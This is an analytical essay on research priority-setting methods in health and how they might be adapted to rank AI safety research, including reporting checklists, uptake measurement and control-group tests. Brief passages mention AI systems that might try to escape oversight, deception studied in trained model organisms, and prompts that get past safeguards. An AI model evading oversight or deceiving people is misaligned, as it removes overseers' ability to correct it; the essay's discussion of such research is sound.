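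None of the three guidelines was written for AI safety. Gattrell and colleagues say that ACCORD isn't intended for fields outside health, though they suggest extending it to areas such as health informatics and AI, and eventually beyond healthcare. But its companion guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests that social and educational scientists may find it useful. DELPHISTAR, a guideline still in development when ACCORD appeared, covers Delphi studies in both medicine and the social sciences. *Do We Need Systematic Reviews of Research Priority Setting?* builds on REPRISE to propose a standard way of framing reviews that compare many priority-setting exercises.

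Researchers already use CREDES outside its original field. *International research priorities for integrated care and cross-boundary working* reports a Delphi study of research priorities that followed CREDES, and describes the guideline as transferable.

### Whether guidelines improve reporting

The audits from Iran, childhood disease and palliative care all covered studies from before the relevant guideline existed, so they show why people wanted guidelines but not whether the guidelines worked. Of the 30 palliative care studies, 24 met at least nine of the 12 quality criteria, but only five reported piloting their questionnaires and only six included a flow chart.

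Rudan expects REPRISE to make reports of priority setting more complete. The evidence Gattrell and colleagues cite for the benefits of reporting guidelines comes from clinical trials, and includes a Cochrane review and a randomised test of an online writing aid. Trials have had such guidelines for much longer, so they are a reasonable guide to what might happen in priority setting.

Authors can fall far short of a reporting guideline. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* checked 400 abstracts from 2015 to 2023 against 15 items of the standard checklist for trial abstracts. The median score was 6.5 items, or 43%. Nearly every abstract stated the trial's objective, which most authors would do without a checklist, but none adequately described how the researchers had assigned patients at random. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot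 rule out that compliance would have been even worse without the guideline.

Publishing a guideline is also easier than getting people to use it. Gattrell and colleagues report that only 15.7% of the guidelines collected on the EQUATOR Network's website mentioned an implementation plan.

The 455 studies that Tong and colleagues collected would make a good baseline for testing whether REPRISE improves reporting. Someone could score a sample of them and a sample of later studies against the checklist. Reporting might have improved without REPRISE, so a stronger test would be for journals to require the checklist from a random half of the authors who submit priority-setting papers.

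### Checking the two AI exercises

The 2025 survey of research areas and the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks had no duty to follow guidelines for health research. The checklists are still a convenient way to find out what a reader can and can't verify. This table uses a dozen items, most of them from REPRISE or ACCORD:

| Item | O'Brien and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clear: technical research, $10 million, two years | Clear: 24 risks, five years, with and without new safeguards |
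| Who chose the items | The authors, after consulting about 15 experts; no list of rejected suggestions in the main text | The authors, using an existing taxonomy, with reasons |
| Recruitment | Authors of example papers, plus literature searches and referrals | Four routes, including self-nomination, with entry requirements |
| Response rate | Given, but some people may have received the survey from colleagues | 20% for two routes, unknown for the others |
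| Criteria | Full wording | Full wording, with examples of each level of harm |
| Definition of consensus | No threshold; variances for some areas | Three conflicting versions |
| Changes between rounds | Not applicable | Describes the feedback, but not how far ratings moved |
| Conflicts of interest | No statement in the main text | None for the core team; a general statement about panelists |
| Funding | No statement in the main text | Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design |
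| Data access | Average scores; no link to individual ratings in the main text | Public data |
| Plans for use | Advice to funders and governments, with no named funder committed to it | Advice to policymakers and companies, with no named user |
| Evaluation | Pilot and limitations, but no review of the process by respondents in the main text | Pilot and limitations, but no reported review by the panel |

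Both teams describe their questions well enough for others to repeat them, which many of the older health studies did not do. The full wording also lets readers see flaws. In the Delphi study, a severe financial loss is $100 million to $10 billion and a catastrophic one starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot with six experts and decided that adding another level would make the survey too demanding.

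### The omissions that matter most

The main text of the 2025 survey has no funding statement, and of the gaps in the table, this one would affect trust the most. The survey advises donors where to put their money, and one of its authors worked for Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors. Six of the survey's ten top-ranked areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities. Readers would read that result differently if a donor who already backed such evaluations had paid for the survey. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a sentence stating who funded the survey would settle the question.

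Saeri and colleagues name their funder, a bank, and say it didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. But two of the study's listed authors worked for the bank, and the panel rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors. Two people could hardly change the results of a panel of 272, so it would be more useful to know what, if anything, the bank's review of the design changed.

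The conflicting definitions of consensus affect fewer results, because they apply only to the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, not to the severity estimates. The methods section, a supplement and the figure captions all require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, while the supplement requires more than 50% and the captions omit this condition. Suppose 20 experts rate a company's responsibility, and 11 ratings are on the median, eight are one point away and one is further off. Then 95% are within a point and 55% are on the median, which counts as consensus under the supplement and the captions but not under the methods section. Any particular consensus is therefore worth checking against the public data before it is cited.

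Dropouts could matter more. Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't finish all three rounds, and the methods section doesn't explain whether their earlier ratings were kept. The sample sizes it gives for the risks, from 34 to 163, match the number who claimed expertise at the start. If the people who left were less worried than those who stayed, removing their answers would raise the estimates. For example, if the 58 put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other 214 put it at 20%, the average would be 17.9% with everyone and 20% without the dropouts. ACCORD has an item on the number of panelists at each step, which would help readers spot this.

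The effect of the extra rounds is also unclear. If ratings barely moved, one round would have given similar results with much less work. If they moved towards the middle, the panel may have learned from the written reasons or just conformed. Comparing the people who changed their ratings with those who didn't, and reading their comments, might show which explanation is more likely.

The feedback included AI-written summaries of experts' comments. In a published example, on AI pursuing its own goals, the summary begins with experts who predict substantial to severe harm and ends with those who doubt that AI has goals. Panelists could open the 12 original comments, but busy ones may have read only the summary. Jünger and colleagues recommend testing feedback on people similar to the panel, but the six-person pilot took place before the first round, so it could not have tested summaries of the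 panel's comments.

### What AI safety would need to add

Medical checklists already include the dates of an exercise, but in AI safety the dates are of little use without a list of what was released at the time. O'Brien and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, as an example of developments since their survey. But the survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and R1 came out on 20 January. People who answered in December hadn't seen it, while the 45 researchers invited in late February could have used it for a month.

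An AI safety report should therefore name the most capable public models when the survey opened and closed, and give the number of responses received before and after any major model release. It should also give a date by which the organisers will repeat the exercise or withdraw the list. Tong and colleagues mention repeating health exercises every three to five years, which would be far too slow for AI safety.

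Readers also need to know how many panelists had seen unreleased models or unpublished company research. In the Delphi study, nine of the 227 experts who gave their type of organisation worked for a frontier AI company (one that develops the most advanced models). Panelists with this access may know that a method has already failed, or that a capability others expect in two years already exists. Organisers should report these panelists' ratings separately if the group is large enough to protect their anonymity.

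If organisers use AI to merge ideas or summarise comments, they should name the model, publish the instructions they gave it and say who checked the output. They should also say whether panelists were allowed to use AI to help them answer. Medicine will need these items too, and Gattrell and colleagues expect to update ACCORD as technology changes.

Sensitive findings need their own reporting item, because publishing every comment could help attackers. The report could state how many ideas and comments the organisers withheld, the general reason for each and who decided. The organisers should also disclose whether the panel rated the withheld ideas, because removing a highly ranked one moves everything below it up a place.

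## Whether priority lists change what gets funded

O'Brien et al. and Saeri et al. both offered advice to decision-makers, but neither named one who had agreed to act on it. The usual way to find out whether anyone did is to measure uptake, meaning how far people go on to fund or study the listed priorities. This involves looking for grants or studies on each topic a few years after the list is published.

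High uptake doesn't prove that a list had any effect. Suppose funders support eight of ten listed topics within five years. If they would have supported seven of them anyway, the list changed one decision. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the list.

It is hardest to tell whether a priority list changed funding when researchers choose the priorities, because they may choose what they are already doing. *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* (Yoshida, Martines and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that some questions may have scored well because research on them was already in progress. A list of such questions would have high uptake even if it had no influence on funders. Low uptake is just as hard to interpret, because the list might lead funders to support only two neglected questions that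 nobody would otherwise have funded.

### The fate of 525 James Lind Alliance priorities

The best-known numbers come from Tatum's master's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, in which she traced what followed from 525 priorities in the Alliance's Top 10s. She found that 17% had led to funded research (an average of 1.67 per list) and 45% to what she called translational work (4.33 per list).

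"Funded research" meant research that was under way or finished. "Translational work" included that plus looser outcomes, such as a funded doctorate or a commissioning brief, in which a funder asks for proposals on a topic. Doctorates usually involve research, so they could arguably count as funded research. Counting them that way would raise the 17%, though Tatum's summary doesn't show by how much.

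The summary is also undated. Tatum had probably done the work by March 2023, when Crocker and colleagues thanked her as a master's student in their report. She used their classification of priorities from lists published between 2016 and 2020, so some lists may have been only two or three years old when she checked them. Designing a clinical trial and winning a grant for it can easily take longer than that, so the 17% would probably have risen with time.

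The summary also doesn't name the source of the outcome data. The Alliance's secretariat collects examples of impact, and some partnerships keep their own records, but Staley and Crowe note that others don't (*More than a Top 10*, 2019). If Tatum relied on such records, a priority would count as unfunded whenever its partnership had stopped keeping track. The records could also overstate a list's effect by crediting it with a study that would have happened anyway.

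Priorities near the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. Funders may have followed the rankings, but the questions that patients and clinicians put first may also be ones that researchers and funders already found compelling. In that case, the same pattern would appear even if no funder had seen the list.

Tatum also found more funded research on priorities that named a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, the four parts of a typical question for a treatment trial. "Does weekly physiotherapy reduce pain more than home exercise in adults with knee arthritis?" has all four, unlike "How can we improve life with arthritis?" Among types of research activity, only evaluating treatments had a significant positive association with funding.

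Perhaps researchers can turn questions like these into grant applications with little extra work. It's also possible that funding schemes suit treatment trials, in which case a Top 10 would have the least effect where it differs most from what funders already support. Tatum tested many characteristics, so one or two of the associations may be due to chance.

Crocker and colleagues compared the subjects on British priority lists with British spending on health research over a similar period, and found that the two differed sharply. Some of the most common subjects on the lists received relatively little money. The researchers take this as a sign that partnerships concentrate on unmet needs, which is plausible. It also means that the lists, many of which were new at the time, had not yet brought spending into line with what patients and clinicians asked for.

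### What made a difference after publication

Interviews can show whether people changed their plans, which counts of grants can't. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had taken part in a workshop, and the other four, three researchers and a funder, had worked with the priorities afterwards.

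Researchers tended to use a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Nobody reported a researcher changing plans to pick up a priority or dropping a topic because it wasn't listed, but the sample was too small to rule this out. Some researchers also said that a list gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant, so without one they might have given up on a study that was eventually funded.

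Staley and Crowe warn that both funders and researchers may cite priorities to legitimise what they had already decided to do. Several interviewees worried that researchers would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority. Some charities put a tick-box on their application forms to count the proposals that address a priority, but this can't distinguish new ideas from relabelled old ones.

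Two people who had worked with the Alliance wrote the interview study, and one of them, Sally Crowe, had helped to set up the Alliance. Its staff also helped to find interviewees. These ties would be more worrying if the findings were flattering, but the pair found little evidence that researchers were following the lists, even though they had good reasons to want the lists to work.

Charities that funded research and had led their own partnership reported more effects from the priorities. They built the priorities into their strategies, invited proposals on them or used them as one criterion for judging applications. One charity's trustees expected staff to report progress on the ten priorities. None of the charities limited their funding to the listed priorities, partly because patients and clinicians are unlikely to suggest some basic science that could turn out to be important.

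Outside funders were harder to persuade. They had their own remits, budgets and review panels, and a Top 10 was one influence among many. People who had led partnerships said that inviting funders to meetings during the partnership wasn't enough to sway their decisions. Working with them after publication, for example on a joint call for proposals, seemed to help more.

Somebody has to do that work, and by then the money has often run out. The same person had led partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. A patient society supported the eczema partnership, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own, and its partnership lost momentum. Some clinical researchers were openly hostile to the partnership on Lyme disease, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities.

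Somebody also has to turn a broad priority into a question a study can answer, and funders sometimes do this badly on their own. One funder issued a call without consulting the partnership and worded it so poorly that nobody could write a proposal to fit it, and the call went unfunded.

Another funding call, about managing continence problems in disabled children, turned out better. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder in Britain, asked for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents helping researchers to apply pointed out that this would miss what families did for themselves. The team added families' own practices to the proposal and won the grant, and two parents became co-investigators.

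A well-written call for proposals can still fail if few researchers have the skills or the interest. The MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, dealt with this by working with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded. A count of British grants might not include that success.

Funders sometimes say that a list led to a grant. *Research Priorities*, a guide to the Alliance's lists, reports that the NIHR credits the dementia partnership with two studies the NIHR funded. The NIHR has also set up a standing call tied to the partnerships, listed by Health and Care Research Wales as *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*. The call is better evidence of influence than a funded study whose topic matches a list, because it wouldn't exist in that form without the partnerships. But the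 NIHR has been the Alliance's partner since 2013, so it has an interest in showing that the lists work, and some of the studies might have won money from its ordinary programmes anyway.

### WHO's 20 newborn priorities after eight years

The newborn health exercise narrowed its 205 ideas to 20 priorities, which WHO published in 2014. In *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014* (2022), Gupta, Rao and colleagues searched for completed and ongoing research on each priority. They covered three literature databases, trial registers and funders' websites from July 2014 to May 2022, and included only studies with a design adequate for the question. They rated the uptake of each priority against criteria fixed in advance.

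Uptake was high for eight priorities and moderate for 11. The remaining one, on training community health workers to treat newborns with sepsis at home, was still unaddressed. Rudan reports its uptake as low, which slightly overstates it. The moderate group ranged from laboratory problems, such as developing a stable surfactant that is simpler to give (surfactant helps premature babies breathe), to practical ones, such as getting more people to clean the umbilical cord with chlorhexidine.

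Gupta and colleagues concluded that researchers had done adequate work on pressing concerns in newborn health. This helps a funder decide what to support next, and the sepsis question stands out as a gap. But their ratings measure how much research took place and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of that research the list caused. Rudan agrees that the list's effect has to be judged against what would have happened without it, and he calls the review a rare attempt at evaluation.

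Several of the priorities concerned wider use of existing treatments, which researchers may well have been studying before 2014. Counting studies from the eight years before the list too would help show whether they were. A topic with ten trials before publication and ten after could have high uptake without any change in research effort.

One of the reviewers, Sachiyo Yoshida, was also first author of the earlier report on the exercise. Reviewers outside WHO could repeat the searches fairly easily.

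### Why the two sets of percentages can't be compared

Someone could put Tatum's 17% next to the 95% of newborn priorities with high or moderate uptake and decide that CHNRI works much better than the Alliance's method. The two analyses measured different things:

| | James Lind Alliance | WHO newborn health |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the questions | Mostly patients, carers and clinicians | Mostly researchers and other specialists |
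| Priorities checked | 525, on many subjects | 20, on one subject |
| Time since publication | Probably seven years at most, and often less | Nearly eight years |
| What counted | Funded research, with looser outcomes counted separately | Completed or ongoing studies of adequate design |
| Source of outcomes | Not named in the summary | Databases, trial registers and funders' websites |
| Result | 17% funded research, 45% translational work | 40% high, 55% moderate, 5% unaddressed |

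Different counting methods could account for much of the gap. For example, a British partnership might list a question about restlessness in dying patients, and a team in Japan might run a trial on it without having heard of the partnership. A worldwide literature search would count that trial, but the partnership's own records probably wouldn't include it.

Uptake also depends on which questions are on the list. Specialists tend to propose studies that somebody is ready to carry out, while a partnership deliberately looks for questions that researchers have overlooked. We should expect lower uptake of the partnership's questions even if both lists influence funders equally.

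Longer and vaguer lists also score higher on this measure. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) reviewed 91 exercises whose lists ranged from five priorities to 588. Almost any new grant in the field would match at least one priority on a list of 588.

### Sixteen funders and an imaginary $100

A list may have little effect because funders want something else. In March 2009, after finishing five CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child deaths, WHO invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva to find out how attractive they found the results. Rudan and colleagues report that sixteen people took part, on condition of anonymity and without committing their organisations to anything.

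They saw the top ten priorities for each of the five causes, 50 in all, which were roughly the best-scoring 5% of the ideas in those exercises. For each cause, they ranked the ten by how likely their own organisation was to fund them and divided an imaginary $100 among them. Equal interest in all ten would have given each priority $10.

The average amounts ran from $2.50 to $20.10. Four priorities stood out, and all were about getting existing care to families:

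- how well community health workers recognise and treat chest infections
- what stops people from using oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea
- how to promote breastfeeding, handwashing and other good care at home
- whether routine home visits help newborns survive

Rudan and colleagues concluded that priorities differed a lot in their appeal to funders. The ranks support this less than the dollar amounts do. If 16 people ranked ten items at random, each item's average rank would have a standard error of about 0.7, and the averages for 50 items would typically range from about 3.9 to 7.1. The actual averages ranged from 3.7 to 7.2, so the ranks are hard to distinguish from chance.

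The dollar amounts look less random, but a few funders could have produced them. If three of the 16 funders put their whole $100 on one priority, it would average $18.75 even if the others gave it nothing. The individual score sheets would show whether many funders supported the four leading priorities or only a few gave them large amounts.

Weak agreement among funders would fit their comments when they discussed the results the next day. Ministries and international organisations seemed to care more about whether a treatment would be affordable and sustainable, while industrial donors might want patents. Funders shared many of the researchers' concerns but also wanted clear and specific ideas, novelty, value for money, internationally competitive teams and a good fit with what they had already funded.

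These last two depend on who applies and on the funder's past grants, so no panel could score them from a one-line research idea. A funder could reasonably leave the top priority unfunded because no strong team had applied to study it. Uptake would then be low even though the funder agreed with the panel.

The meeting didn't directly test whether funders and researchers rank ideas differently. Researchers had already picked the 50 ideas, and Rudan and colleagues don't report how the funders' order compared with the researchers' scores. They also didn't check what the 16 organisations went on to fund. They concluded that exercises should involve funders from the start, and that tracing an exercise's effect on funding would be even harder.

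McGregor and colleagues reviewed 91 priority-setting exercises, which they found by searching for reports up to March 2014. Researchers took part in all of them, but donors took part in only 16%. For 78% of the exercises, the reports gave no evidence of a strategy for carrying out the priorities or following them up. Almost half of the exercises produced a list without ranking it, which leaves funders free to pick whatever is easiest or closest to their current work.

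Organisers often write their report as soon as the list is ready, so some of the 78% may have followed up later without publishing anything. McGregor and colleagues still concluded that the published evidence was too limited to assess what priority setting had achieved. Yoshida (2019) judged that CHNRI exercises met most of the requirements for good practice, but funders can ignore even a well-run exercise.

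### A test with a control group

To separate a list's effect from what would have happened anyway, we need similar questions that didn't make the list. The James Lind Alliance produces these every time. About 20 to 30 questions reach each final workshop, and those that finish 11th or lower miss the Top 10. Crocker and colleagues found that most of the 101 partnerships they examined had published the full order, so the test could start with existing data:

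1. Take the questions ranked 8th to 10th and those ranked 11th to 13th in every partnership that published its order.
2. Give them to a searcher who doesn't know the ranks, and have that person look for funded studies on each question over the same number of years.
3. Compare the share of questions with funded studies in the two groups.

Another workshop might have ordered the questions differently, so it is partly luck whether a question finishes 10th or 11th. Questions just inside and just outside the Top 10 should therefore have had about the same chance of funding before the ranking, and a clear gap in funding afterwards would suggest that a place in the Top 10 affects what gets funded.

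Suppose 80 partnerships have usable data, which gives 240 questions just inside the Top 10 and 240 just outside. If 17% of the first group and 10% of the second had led to funded research, the gap would be 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. That would be fairly good evidence of an effect. A gap of 3 points could easily be chance, so the test could miss a small effect.

Participants know where the cut-off falls and may argue hardest over tenth place. A question that makes the list this way may have unusually determined supporters, who might also raise money for it. If the partnership kept the ranking from the last round of small groups, before everyone discusses the Top 10 together, the analysts could use it to check for this.

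Partnerships also publish their shortlists, so funders can read about the 11th question. This would shrink the gap and make the Top 10 look less influential than it is. A funder might instead move a grant from the 11th question to the 10th. The gap would then exaggerate the change, because the first group would gain a study and the second would lose one, while the total amount of research stayed the same. The test also can't show what the whole exercise achieved, such as bringing new money to a neglected disease.

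A similar check on the WHO list would be quick. Gupta and colleagues' method would work equally well on the ideas ranked 21st to 40th in the newborn exercise. If eight of those also had high uptake, the published list probably made little difference. With only 20 ideas in each group, though, even a difference of eight to three could be chance, so it would be worth including more of the other 185 ideas.

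Choosing topics at random would be more reliable than either comparison. A funder with 40 topics that a panel rated almost equally could pick 20 at random for this year's call and hold the rest until next year. Any difference between the two groups in the number of studies during the first year would then be due to the call or to chance. No topic would be delayed by more than a year, and the panel had no strong view about which should go first.

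### Tracing the effect of the 2025 AI safety survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the 2025 survey, cited it when advising the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on a 2025 plan for federal AI research. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* mentions the survey as one reason the institute is well placed to comment, and then recommends four research goals.

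Two of the goals fit the survey's results well: to improve assessments of models' security, reliability and capabilities, and to evaluate and secure systems of several AI agents. The goal on supply chains and infrastructure must rest partly on other grounds, since datacentre security came only 34th. The remaining goal, monitoring what adversaries' AI can do, is closer to intelligence work than to the research the survey covered. So even the survey's publisher combined the ranking with other aims, as the funders in Geneva said they would.

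This citation showed the survey to people who plan federal research, but it isn't evidence that they used it, because IAPS was promoting its own work and doesn't control the budget. A call for proposals that cited the survey as a reason for its choice of topics would be much stronger evidence. Funding that merely matched the survey's leading areas would be weak evidence, because some of them were already getting money. Open Philanthropy, for example, had already funded benchmarks of AI agents.

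The survey has a cut-off of its own, because O'Brien and colleagues highlighted the top 15 areas. Someone could compare funding for the areas just inside that group with funding for those just outside, before and after publication in May 2025. These figures are invented:

| Areas | Funding in the year before | Funding in the year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 11th to 15th | $6 million | $14 million | $8 million |
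| Ranked 16th to 20th | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |

Funding might be growing across all of AI safety, so the $8 million increase alone would be weak evidence that the survey had an effect. The areas just outside the top 15 show roughly how much funding would have grown without the survey, which leaves $3 million that might be due to it. With five areas in each group, that difference could also be due to a single large grant. The comparison would be more convincing if the same pattern followed several later surveys.

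A funder that plans to use the next ranking could better estimate how much it changes their decisions by first writing down the grants they intend to make. Suppose the funder plans to divide $10 million among five areas and gives that plan to an outsider for safekeeping. After reading the ranking, it moves $2 million from interpretability to monitoring AI agents. The $2 million is a reasonable estimate of the ranking's effect, as long as staff didn't already know the results and nothing else changed their minds in the meantime. The funder could make other influences less likely by reading the ranking a week after writing the plan.

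## Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

A ranking that changes what funders pay for helps only if its method suits the field. The health and conservation methods rest on several assumptions that may not hold for AI, including that the problem will look much the same when the research ends and that more research does no harm.

### A problem that changes slowly

Most early CHNRI exercises set a ten-year horizon for results. An AI safety panel using that horizon would be guessing about systems nobody has built, but organisers can choose a different one without changing the method. *Setting research priorities to achieve long-term health targets in Iran* used five years, to match the country's national plans.

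COVID-19 forced health researchers to work faster. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and less than two weeks later experts met in Geneva to agree on the most urgent questions, according to *Identifying Research Trends and Gaps in the Context of COVID-19*. Scoring exercises took longer. *Global research priorities on COVID-19 for maternal, newborn, child and adolescent health* (Ahmed, Maamri and colleagues, 2021) describes an expedited CHNRI exercise that WHO ran from July to December 2020. Its time horizon was only two years, and it added a timeliness criterion, whether an answer would come soon enough to help in the pandemic. The paper appeared almost a year after the scoring ended.

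*Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* (Polašek, Wazny and colleagues, 2022) set priorities for poorer countries and gave the time frame as "urgent". The team invited 642 members of a global health society, 79 of whom proposed questions, and 52 people scored the final list of 192 questions. Barriers to fair access to vaccines ranked first. The exercise took about seven months from protocol to publication, but the team didn't write the protocol until September 2021, more than a year and a half into the emergency.

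The method can be fairly quick, but organisers tend to start late and then don't revise the list afterwards. *Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens* (Antonio, Pulik and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 125 publications. Among the 30 that reported how long the exercise took, the average was about three months. Only eight of the 125 planned to review progress, and three stated how long their priorities would stay valid.

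Priorities can become outdated quickly. *Machine Learning–Based Approach for Identifying Research Gaps* reports that three months after WHO published its first COVID-19 roadmap, a study of 4,087 researchers, health workers and others found that the roadmap still applied but new priorities had appeared. The roadmap also didn't anticipate long COVID, which *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects* cites as a reason to update such documents regularly.

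Preparation can remove much of the delay. *Lessons learnt from developing and applying research priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antonio, Alobo and colleagues, 2024) recommends assembling experts before the next outbreak. *Living Rapid Research Needs Appraisal (RRNA) for Priority Diseases Protocol* (de Swart, Spasenoska and colleagues, 2026) sets out a 14-day search for evidence gaps. A permanent team keeps the software and search terms ready, and trained reviewers in different time zones share the screening. The search covers only diseases with little existing research, which is one reason it can be fast.

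AI safety researchers could keep a similar panel on call to rescore the leading areas after each major model release. This would keep the ranking current, but it wouldn't make the research faster. A two-year study of the prompts that get past one model's safeguards may be useless by the time it ends. The panel should therefore adapt the timeliness criterion and ask whether the answer would still apply to models released after the study. Research on how well monitors keep up as models improve would probably meet this criterion.

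### Harm that experts can count

CHNRI's questions about disease burden rely on death counts, which don't exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Pandemic planners have a similar problem because they must compare known diseases with ones that have barely spread or don't exist yet.

*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains how WHO chose which diseases to compare in 2017. A committee of 24 experts first scored ten of the candidate diseases from 0 to 1,000, a technique adapted from environmental horizon scans, and kept five. Adding eight diseases from an earlier list gave 13 to compare on criteria such as how easily each spreads between people.

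The experts used a relative scale because no accepted absolute standard exists for poorly understood diseases. Only the differences between scores counted, so rating two diseases 3 and 5 had the same effect as rating them 7 and 9. The team then removed or reweighted the criteria one at a time, which changed some scores a lot but had little effect on the order of the diseases.

The final list included coronavirus diseases such as SARS, three years before a related virus caused COVID-19. That is encouraging, but SARS was easy to think of because it had already caused a serious outbreak. Si Mehand and colleagues acknowledge that the diseases with the most support had all recently caused major outbreaks. An AI safety panel would probably have the same bias towards recent failures.

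People will also score things they can't know. In *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*, a French study, 98 physicians rated 95 diseases or groups of diseases on ten criteria, including incidence and fatality rate. One of the 95 was "Disease X", WHO's name for a threat nobody has identified, and it finished among the top 15. Nobody can know the fatality rate of an unidentified disease, though Disease X may still deserve its place. *Priority pathogens* (2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, only rates 24 families of pathogens as high, medium or low, and describes the ratings as expert opinion.

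WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) offers a better response by relying less on guessing the exact threat. For the report, more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens. It compares studying only familiar threats to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. It recommends some research on every pathogen family, even those that seem low-risk, and extra work on "prototype" pathogens that could help researchers understand related ones.

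An AI version could fund some work on every broad type of failure, such as deception or theft of model weights. The closest equivalent to a prototype pathogen is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. Some respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggested using model organisms to uncover hidden capabilities, although one concern was that unsuspected ones would be much harder to find. The comparison with viruses is also imperfect because related viruses share much of their biology, while deception in a small model may work quite differently from deception in a much larger one.

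An absolute scale has worse problems. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or a worldwide lock-in of authoritarian rule. They admit that the lock-in might be as bad as about 100 million deaths. If experts can't agree on the total harm within a factor of 100, a question about preventing 5% of it has no clear meaning. Experts can still say which of two problems they would rather see solved, which is enough to divide a safety budget but not to decide its size.

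### People who can speak for those at risk

In a priority setting partnership, patients contribute what they have learned from living with a disease. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing them. The public therefore seems the closest equivalent to patients. People have experience of present harms, such as fraud using a cloned voice, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

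Some public panels on AI have already met. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and an assembly of 40 citizens that produced 20 proposals. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, people used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The first two worries overlap with risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated among the five most severe (weapons and cyberattacks, and false information). Privacy isn't among those five, so a public panel might well give it more weight than the experts did.

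In Scotland, 99 people spent a day discussing AI at a stakeholder assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Both events show that people outside the field can work through the subject and produce proposals, but choosing research questions is a different task, and neither event is good evidence that they can do it.

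Xiyue (2026) likes the idea of citizens' assemblies on AI but argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general commitment to deliberative democracy doesn't settle which AI decisions suit them. In setting research priorities, the decisions that suit them best are the value judgments. An assembly could decide how much weight to give a small chance of disaster relative to harm that is already happening, then divide an imaginary $100 between types of harm, much as CHNRI's stakeholders were meant to weight the criteria. Researchers would still judge which studies could succeed.

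An assembly could also comment on a draft ranking. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* describes five possible formats, including one in which citizens review AI summits and scientific reports.

### A large and independent pool of experts

AI safety is a small field, but it has enough experts to form a panel. The 2025 survey had about as many respondents as the COVID-19 exercise for poorer countries, although fewer people were invited. But the COVID-19 scorers each received all 192 questions, with five criteria per question, or 960 possible answers, while the AI experts rated only the areas they knew.

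Independent judgments are harder to get in AI safety. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape oversight. O'Brien and colleagues list Open Philanthropy as a funder of both Redwood and Epoch AI, which forecasts AI capabilities. Researchers at the two organisations may disagree about a lot, but people who share funders, employers and reading lists are more likely to make the same mistakes.

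A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of experts = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the size of the panel and r is the average correlation between two experts' errors. If r is 0, fifty experts count as fifty. The table assumes a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group:

| Panel | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|
| 50 from one group | 8.5 |
| 500 from one group | 9.8 |
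| 25 from each of two groups whose errors are unrelated | 14.7 |

Nobody has measured the correlation in AI safety, and no two groups are completely unrelated. Still, the example suggests organisers should recruit from neighbouring fields, such as computer security and statistics, before recruiting more of the same people. Conflict-of-interest rules won't solve this, because people with nothing to gain can share a mistaken belief.

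Health panels aren't fully independent either. The COVID-19 scorers all belonged to the same society, and two helped manage the exercise. But 27 of the 52 worked in poorer countries, so the panel at least had experience of different health systems.

### Access to what researchers study

Once someone has isolated a virus, laboratories around the world can study samples of it. A few companies control the most advanced AI models, and outsiders can usually test them only in the ways those companies allow.

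This matters less for some research. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that make models behave better. They ran most of their tests on small models that anyone can download, and published their code, so a university could repeat the work.

But the researchers also tested whether an AI system could improve a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5, from the AI company Anthropic, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated test of behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic. Even with $10 million, an outside team couldn't have run this test without the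 company's help.

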